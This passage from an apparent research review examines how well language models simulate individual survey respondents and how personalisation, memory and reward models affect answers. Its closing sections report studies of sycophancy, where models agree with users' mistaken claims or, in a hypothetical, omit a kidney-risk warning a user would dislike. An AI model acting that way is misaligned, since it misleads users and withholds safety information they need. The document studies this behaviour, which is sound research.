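One important difference is that Park and colleagues tested their model on the same questions it was trained on, with different people, whereas Peng and colleagues tested theirs on entirely new questions. Fine-tuning seems to teach a model which kinds of people give which answers to particular questions, and this knowledge may not transfer to new ones. Results from the collection of social science experiments fit this explanation. One fine-tuned model explained 7.6% of the variation in deviations for the studies it had trained on, but only 0.7% for studies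 it hadn't seen, where an untuned GPT-4o-mini explained 1.8%. This can't be the whole explanation, since Toubia and colleagues' model also got worse, though that training run was small.

### Simulated people follow the party line

A model can also treat people as more typical of their group than they are. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse argued that most citizens form their opinions issue by issue, and that only the politically engaged hold views that fit together as an ideology. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) gave three models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real participants in three American surveys, and had the models answer as those people. They found that the simulated respondents behaved more like Converse's politically engaged minority.

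Opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and health care for veterans, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated among the simulated people as among the real ones. Party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in the simulated answers as in the real ones. The newest commercial model tested, GPT-6.1 Sol, was the most extreme on every measure. In one survey, its simulated members of the same party differed from each other less than half as much as real members did.

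Knowing little about each person should not make a model exaggerate the role of party. Suppose 60% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats support a bill, and the parties are equally large. Party then explains 4% of the variation in support. A model that knows only people's parties, and answers yes for 60% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats, will reproduce that 4% exactly. If it answers yes for 70% and 30% instead, party explains 16%, four times the real figure. Bang and colleagues tested a simple program that drew each answer at random from the real answers of the person's party. Its answers on unrelated issues were only about half as correlated as real people's. The models were therefore giving party too much weight.

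This supports the idea that assistants given a brief description predict an exaggerated type of person. In Park and colleagues' study, richer information reduced the exaggeration but didn't remove it. The average correlation between pairs of answers was 0.36 for twins built from demographics, 0.21 for those with interviews and survey answers, and 0.12 for real people. Twins with the full record also agreed slightly more often with the actual person than with a simulation based on their demographics. Twins built from a short paragraph people wrote about themselves leaned heavily towards the stereotype.

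Common attempts to make simulated people less stereotyped mostly add randomness. Bang and colleagues raised the temperature, told models that real people hold mixed views, and added invented life stories. The correlations fell, but the simulated people became inconsistent. A real person who disagrees with their party on taxes usually still disagrees a week later. With one of the models, an open version of Qwen, the simulated people's answers were only 33% to 59% as stable as real people's answers given ten days apart.

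Bang and colleagues had more success when they gave each simulated person lasting quirks, such as more liberal views on crime than most people with similar politics. They made these quirks more common in people who paid little attention to politics, in line with Converse's theory. When they compared methods at about the same level of consistency as real people, this one matched human correlations best in all six combinations of open model and survey. But they chose the quirks at random, so the method makes the simulated group more realistic without making any member a better match for the real person whose age and party it shares.

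### Other tests with panels and posts

Two studies from 2026 used panels, surveys that question the same people year after year, and got quite different results. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) got the more favourable results in *Synthetic Personalities*. They built twins of 500 people from a German panel with more than 900 answers per person in a single year. On 183 questions withheld from the twins' records, their best accuracy was 78.8% and best correlation was 0.59. They calculated the correlation across people, as Peng and colleagues did, so predicting the average answer to each question couldn't have produced it. By the bell-curve calculation, a correlation of 0.59 would put two people in the right order about 70% of the time.

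The twins improved as Kinzinger and Hartmann gave them more of each person's answers, although the gains shrank as more were added. Giving a model the answers also worked better than giving it a written summary of the person. The panel covers employment, family life, household equipment and how people spend their time, and many of these facts make others more or less likely. For example, someone who has said she is retired is unlikely to report a long commute. These connections may explain much of the difference from Peng and colleagues' result, where the new studies had less to do with the records.

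In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) set models the harder task of using a Dutch panel's answers from before 2023 to predict what the same people said later. With no information about the person, GPT-5.4 matched 47.8% of answers to the panel's regular questions. It matched 53.1% when given background facts, a summary of the person's earlier answers and the most relevant of those answers. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 53.6%.

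The twins did best on questions that most people answer the same way and on people with common patterns of answers, and worst on people with rare patterns. Shalizi's comparison with partial pooling would lead us to expect this. Jia and colleagues also sorted the real people and, separately, the twins into groups with similar answers. The two sets of groups usually matched no better than chance. Personal information made the overall distribution of answers considerably more realistic, but the twins still didn't resemble or differ from each other as the real people did.

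Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, came closer to the situation in pretraining by giving models a person's own writing. They put each person's Facebook posts into the context of GPT-4, Llama 3.1, Gemma and Mistral, and had the models fill in a 60-question personality questionnaire as that person. The posts didn't consistently improve the answers over giving the models no text, and adding more posts didn't reliably reduce the errors. The models often stayed near the middle of the scale even for people with very high or low scores.

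When the researchers gave GPT-4 a person's actual personality scores instead of posts, it could produce answers that fit them, especially for extraversion and neuroticism, so its main difficulty was inferring personality from the posts. All four models are now old, and posts about football or the weather may reveal little about how anxious someone feels.

### From questionnaires back to pretraining

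These studies directly test whether assistants can stand in for particular people, but they test only indirectly what pretraining teaches, because almost all of them used post-trained models. Sorensen and colleagues found that post-training can leave too little probability for a person's less likely answers, which would also exaggerate party differences. For example, a model might learn in pretraining that 60% of Republicans support a bill, then answer yes for 80% of them after post-training makes its probabilities more extreme. Bang and colleagues didn't compare base models with post-trained ones, so their results can't show which stage of training produced the exaggeration.

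Some of the answers from Toubia and colleagues' twins also look more like an assistant's than a person's. When asked whether they would accept a vaccine with a 5% risk of death to avoid a 10% risk of dying from flu, about 45% of people refused, but only 4% of the twins did. Nearly all the twins (98.8%) correctly answered that 54 African countries belong to the United Nations. The twins' answers to such questions are a poor guide to what the underlying model could predict about people, because Binz and colleagues' results suggest that post-training replaces human biases with correct answers.

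In one of Ahn and colleagues' four datasets, the predictions came from a base model, the original GPT-3. These predictions varied 99% as much as people's answers, compared with 49% to 63% in the other three datasets, and explained the largest share of individual deviations, 10.8%. This fits the evidence that post-training narrows the range of voices. But the dataset contains only four suitable questions, all about political attitudes, and in Twin-2K-500, personal records help most with politics. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of post-training from that of the subject.

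Predicting someone's questionnaire answers also differs from the pretraining task. In pretraining, a model predicts the next words on a web page from the same person's earlier words, and a person's own posts do help with that. It rarely has to predict a rating from a list of 500 other ratings. Someone's earlier remarks about her dog help predict her next remark about the dog, but they are little help in predicting whether she would gamble to avoid a loss. A model could therefore be good at continuing people's writing and still be bad at predicting how they would fill in a questionnaire.

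A model that predicts well can also score low on individual fidelity, because the best forecast for someone whose record contains no useful clues is the population's distribution of answers, as in the email example. The ridge regression is stronger evidence against the claim that models predict individuals well, because it used information in the records that the language models did not.

Even the successful predictions may not depend on how people word things. Park and colleagues had a model reduce each interview to bullet points that kept the facts but not the person's own words. The twins' accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 68.7%, so their predictions were based almost entirely on what people had said about their lives and opinions.

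## What this means for personalisation

Personalisation, which means adapting a model's output to a particular user, covers three tasks. A model can write as the user would, for example when it drafts her emails. It can predict which of several answers she will prefer. Or it can give her a good answer, which may not be the one she would have picked.

Suppose two people ask a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe with blood pressure medication. One, a novice, types "can i take ibuprofen with my blood pressure pills". The other, a pharmacist, names the blood pressure drugs, lisinopril and hydrochlorothiazide, and asks about the risk to the kidneys. The novice's message is typical of patients' questions, which *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) describes as often short, in everyday words and missing important facts.

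Pretraining directly rewards a model for continuing each message as its writer would. After a medical question, a novice might add that her back is killing her, while a pharmacist might add a test result. Pretraining less directly rewards predicting which answer each of them would prefer. The novice may be hoping for a yes and the pharmacist may want to know the mechanism, but web pages seldom record which of two answers a reader liked better.

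A good answer has the same medical content for both. Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, and combining it with those two drugs can harm the kidneys. The novice needs this in plain words, along with a question about which pills she takes. According to a prompt in *MIRA* (2026), a benchmark for medical answers, a user's wording should change the language of the answer but not its substance. Pretraining helps with this only indirectly. A model learns medicine, how novices write, and how people on forums reply to them, but the loss rewards predicting the reply somebody posted, even if it was bad advice.

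### Context or weights

The simplest way to personalise a model is to put the user's earlier messages or documents in its context. If there are too many to fit, software can retrieve the most relevant passages. It can also save short notes, usually called memories, and add them to later conversations. These methods leave the model unchanged, so they work only if it can already use what it reads about a person.

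Other methods change the model for each user. A popular one, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original weights unchanged, so a company can store one small file per person. However, *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026) cites evidence that further training on a narrow collection of text can damage a model's general abilities, including following instructions.

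If models learned during pretraining how individuals differ, context about a user should be enough to personalise them, and if they didn't, their weights have to change. Personalisation isn't a clean test of these two views, because post-training can make a model worse at adopting a voice that its prompt asks for. When context falls short and changing the weights succeeds, the model may have learned about the user, or the change may only have undone some of the damage from post-training.

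Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *PerFit*, examined what personal information does inside a model. They gave Llama 2 the same requests with and without relevant material from a user's history and compared the average activations. The material shifted the activations in a similar direction for everybody, with smaller differences between users. PerFit therefore trains changes to the activations instead of the weights:

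$$h' = h + R^{\top}(Wh + b - Rh)$$

*h* stands for the activations at one layer, and *R* picks out a few directions in them. *Rh* is the current position along those directions, and *Wh* + *b* is the learned target position. PerFit applies the formula twice, first with *R*, *W* and *b* trained on all users and then with a second set trained on one user. On average, it trains 92.3% fewer parameters than a leading method that gives each user a LoRA.

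Liu and colleagues tested it on about 100 users per task, chosen for their long histories. The scores below measure how much the wording of the model's text overlaps with what the user wrote, with a maximum of 1.

| Method | News headlines | Titles of scholarly papers | Reworded tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No personal information | 0.030 | 0.145 | 0.126 |
| Four of the user's documents in context | 0.110 | 0.169 | 0.164 |
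| One LoRA trained on all users | 0.186 | 0.476 | 0.527 |
| PerFit | 0.207 | 0.521 | 0.525 |

Most of the improvement came with a LoRA shared by all users, which can't capture differences between them. The model probably learned from this training what headlines and titles in the dataset look like. The methods that relied on context had no such training, so their low scores are weak evidence about whether context can convey who the user is. Per-user changes seem to matter more in predicting which tag a user gave a film, where the shared LoRA was right 47.8% of the time and PerFit 63.0%.

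Developers can also personalise the reward. In the earlier example about taking a job abroad, a reward model that pooled everyone's comparisons couldn't distinguish a firmly divided group from an indifferent one. A personalised reward model receives the user, *u*, as an extra input:

$$P(u \text{ prefers } y_1 \text{ to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1, u) - r(x, y_2, u)\big)$$

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of predicting individual users' preferences. Training a separate reward model for each user worked well, and a method that also learned from other users did up to 6% better. The gap between methods reached 36% when users strongly disagreed.

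Real users may not disagree much. In the one dataset with human judgements, five annotators compared summaries of Reddit posts, and each agreed with the majority's choice 81% to 87% of the time. Personalising the reward models also lowered their scores on safety and reasoning tests by up to 20%.

Few people give a chatbot enough feedback to train a model of their own. In *PersonalLLM*, Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025) argue that collecting that much data, or storing separate weights for everyone, is impractical, and that systems must learn from similar users. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (2026) proposes training components that many users share and combining them to suit each request. Such a system represents a person as a mixture of common traits, which is closer to modelling types of people than to modelling an individual.

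PsychAdapter feeds scores for characteristics such as extraversion, age and depression directly into a language model's layers, according to Stanford HAI's *Today's AI Talks Like “Nobody.” New Research Gives It Real Personality*. Its developers trained it on about 500,000 tweets and 700,000 blog posts, after separate models had estimated each writer's traits from the text. In the preprint, *PsychAdapter* (2024), users can set a trait anywhere from three standard deviations below average to three above. Expert raters found that the generated text matched the intended personality with 87% accuracy and the intended mental health with 97%.

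PsychAdapter is based on the assumption that a prompt is too imprecise to set a personality trait, since "extravert" names a category, not a degree. But the raters judged traits, not resemblance to a particular person. PsychAdapter would treat two people with the same trait scores identically, whereas Soni and colleagues' author-conditioned training gives a model a person's own earlier writing.

### Tests of imitation

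Writing as the user would is the task closest to pretraining, yet assistants do it badly when they can rely only on the context. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization* (Sawant, 2026) tested the post-trained model Qwen 3 by having it write posts in the style of 50 bloggers. Each prompt gave a neutral summary of what a real post was about. LUAR, a network trained to recognise authors, then scored how similar the results were to the blogger's real posts.

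| Text compared with a blogger's real posts | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Model with no information about the blogger | 0.484 |
| Model with the blogger's posts, style measurements and other people's posts to avoid | 0.494 |
| Model with a description of the blogger's style | 0.502 |
| Model with five of the blogger's posts | 0.508 |
| Posts by a different blogger | 0.626 |
| Other posts by the same blogger | 0.756 |

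All four versions scored below 0.626, the similarity between two different human authors. The first version had no personalisation and serves as the control for the other three. Using five sample posts closed only about 9% of the gap between the control and the blogger's own writing.

The model did write differently for different bloggers. LUAR scored two generated texts aimed at the same blogger as more similar than two aimed at different bloggers about 92% of the time. Some of this difference may come from subject matter, since the prompts summarised each blogger's own posts. The generated text was closer to the right blogger's real posts than to a wrong blogger's only about 63% of the time.

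In *PersonalBench*, a fuller version of the study, Sawant (2026) concludes that closing the gap probably requires changing the weights. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't change any weights or include any base models. A base model continuing a blogger's archive would be doing a task much closer to pretraining, and might score higher.

Sawant also had an AI judge check each text for five traits of the blogger's style. The judge found 54% of the traits in texts the model wrote from a style description, but only 43% in the blogger's real posts. The imitations can hardly be more like the blogger's writing than the real posts are. The style description and the judge's five traits both came from asking a model to list the blogger's most noticeable habits, so the judge was largely checking whether the writer had followed a list much like its own.

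Newer models did little better in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026). The researchers chose 100 Amazon reviewers with unusually consistent styles. Each of six models read three reviews by one person and wrote a new one about a different kind of product. An imitation succeeded if LUAR rated it similar enough to count as the same author's work. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 2.5% of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 1.5%, while GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 never succeeded.

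Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 32.5% of the time, but largely by copying. For example, one reviewer had written "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part", and Gemini replaced "fitbit" with "the developers". With each of two prompts, about 700 of its sentences exactly matched sentences it had read, even though one of the prompts strongly warned against copying. Gupta and Ishihara found 58 exact matches when they compared reviews by the same person with each other.

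Samples of someone's writing help a model imitate them somewhat. In *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025), programs that predict who wrote a text picked the intended author more often when the model was given examples of that person's writing. Without examples, the programs still did better than chance, mostly because the texts covered subjects that person wrote about.

Changing the weights had a much larger effect. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), graduates of leading American writing programmes and three AI models wrote short passages in the style of 50 acclaimed authors, including Margaret Atwood and Han Kang. Other graduates then chose between a human's passage and a model's without knowing which was which. When the models had only instructions and examples, the odds of these readers choosing the AI passage as closer to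 the author's style were 0.16 to 1. After the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on an author's complete works, the odds were about 8 to 1.

The human competitors were imitators too, so the result doesn't mean that the model wrote as well as Atwood. It also doesn't show what the model learned from fine-tuning. The model's success had almost no relationship to how much of an author's work it had trained on, which is surprising if it was gradually learning a voice. An AI detector flagged 97% of the passages written from prompts but only 3% of those from fine-tuned models, and the clichés that had put expert readers off mattered much less after fine-tuning. Much of the gain may therefore have come from removing the assistant's habits. Fine-tuning a model on a different author's books and giving it the same task would help settle this.

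Pretraining had probably also covered these famous authors, so a person with forty emails is a harder case.

### Whether people prefer personalised answers

Most requests to a chatbot don't call for an imitation of the user. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) used 550 real conversations from 50 people to study, step by step, whether information about a user improves ordinary answers.

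Models first had to extract lasting facts about each user, and they often inferred too much. They inferred from one translation request that the user "is learning French", and from a fictional cover letter that the user had five years of marketing experience. The models then had to decide which facts should affect the answer to a new request. Human annotators marked about 20% of the facts as relevant, while models marked 40% to 60%. One small model treated a user's creativity as relevant to a simple factual question.

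In the last step, the models wrote answers using only the facts that people had judged relevant, so poor selection of facts couldn't make the answers worse. Three annotators compared each answer with a generic one and rated 54.6% of the personalised answers as no better. On a scale where 3 meant no preference, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged slightly above 3, and two open-weight models averaged below 3.

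AI judges rated the same personalised answers higher than people did. Several open-weight judges scored answers higher when they openly mentioned a fact about the user, as in "Given your interest in machine learning", though this made almost no difference to the human ratings. A developer who relied on such judges could train a model to mention the user's interests constantly without making its answers more useful.

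The annotators did not know the users and agreed with each other only modestly. A user might value an adjustment that means nothing to anyone else, so the study may underestimate how much personalisation helps. But *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a similar result for stored memories. Annotators preferred the answer that used memories in 38.7% of comparisons and the one without them in 41.9%. When the prompt called for more aggressive personalisation, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%. A cautious prompt did best, with annotators preferring the answer that used memories in 43.3% of comparisons.

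Irrelevant memories can distort a model's answer. In an example from *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026), a user asked for a gift for a cat, and unrelated stored preferences, including "reunion" and "lively", steered the answer towards a party. Digital twins match individuals only weakly, which suggests that even a relevant record may not be enough for a model to predict how a person will react to a new question.

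### What the user wants to hear

A correct prediction about the user can also make an answer worse. If the novice with the ibuprofen has complained about over-cautious doctors, a model might correctly predict that she would prefer an answer without the warning about her kidneys. A reward model trained on her ratings could then lead the assistant to leave the warning out. Researchers call this kind of behaviour sycophancy.

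People's ratings favour agreement, though less than one might expect. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, analysed three collections of human choices between replies. In Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on models' answers, the preferred reply was the more agreeable one 28.4% of the time and the less agreeable one 19.8%, with ties in the rest. Often the user was right, so agreeing was appropriate. But when users made mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, the gap grew from 8.6 percentage points to 23.4. In a collection designed to represent diverse values, people slightly favoured the less agreeable reply to such claims.

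*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested whether knowing a user makes a model more agreeable. For two weeks, 38 American students used a chatbot for their ordinary questions, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then asked five models for advice about ten personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts whose readers had decided the poster was in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the person had done anything wrong.

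The models answered with no context, with a student's full conversations, or with a memory profile that summarised what those conversations revealed about the student. The changes are in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic answers with no context | Change with full conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
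| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

The results don't support the conclusion that the models had worked out what each student wanted to hear. In the two models where the researchers could check, agreement had no significant relationship to how accurately the model had inferred the student's personality. Conversations that had nothing to do with the student also raised agreement, by 15 points in Llama and 9 in Gemini. The memory profiles came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which may have had more effect than anything in the profile.

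On political topics, however, predicting the user better did lead to more mirroring. Jain and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini explain policies on subjects such as immigration and taxes, and the students rated how closely each explanation matched their own views. Conversation history brought the explanations closer to those views only when the model had inferred the student's politics correctly. When the inference was very accurate, the rating rose by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. Some students might welcome explanations that mirror their views, but these are a poor way to learn about immigration policy.

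The effect hasn't disappeared, although the models in that study are no longer new and GPT-5.1's result shows that it isn't inevitable. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on 3,298 messages from invented users and counted agreement only where the claim needed correction or qualification. Placing the user's profile directly before the message raised this agreement by 6.97 points. A conversation with a different invented user also raised it, which again suggests that the effect doesn't require accurate knowledge of the person.

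The way software stores memories can add to the problem. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, generated conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken belief to an assistant, then asked models a related question. On moral questions that GPT-5.2 had answered correctly with no context, it switched to the user's mistaken view 5.7% of the time when it could read the whole conversation, and 41.2% of the time when given only the notes saved by Mem0, a popular memory system. The effect was much smaller on science and medicine, where the rate rose from 1.1% to 3.5%.

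Mem0 had reduced each moral conversation to one or two short notes. These tended to keep what the user believed and leave out the assistant's objections, so the model received the mistake without the correction. If the user had admitted the mistake, the notes usually reflected that, and the switching rate fell from 42.1% to 6.9%. Accurate notes could also help when the user had been right and the model wrong, leading the model to the correct answer on 72% to 87% of the moral questions. Bensal and colleagues reduced the harm by having the memory system process both sides of the conversation.
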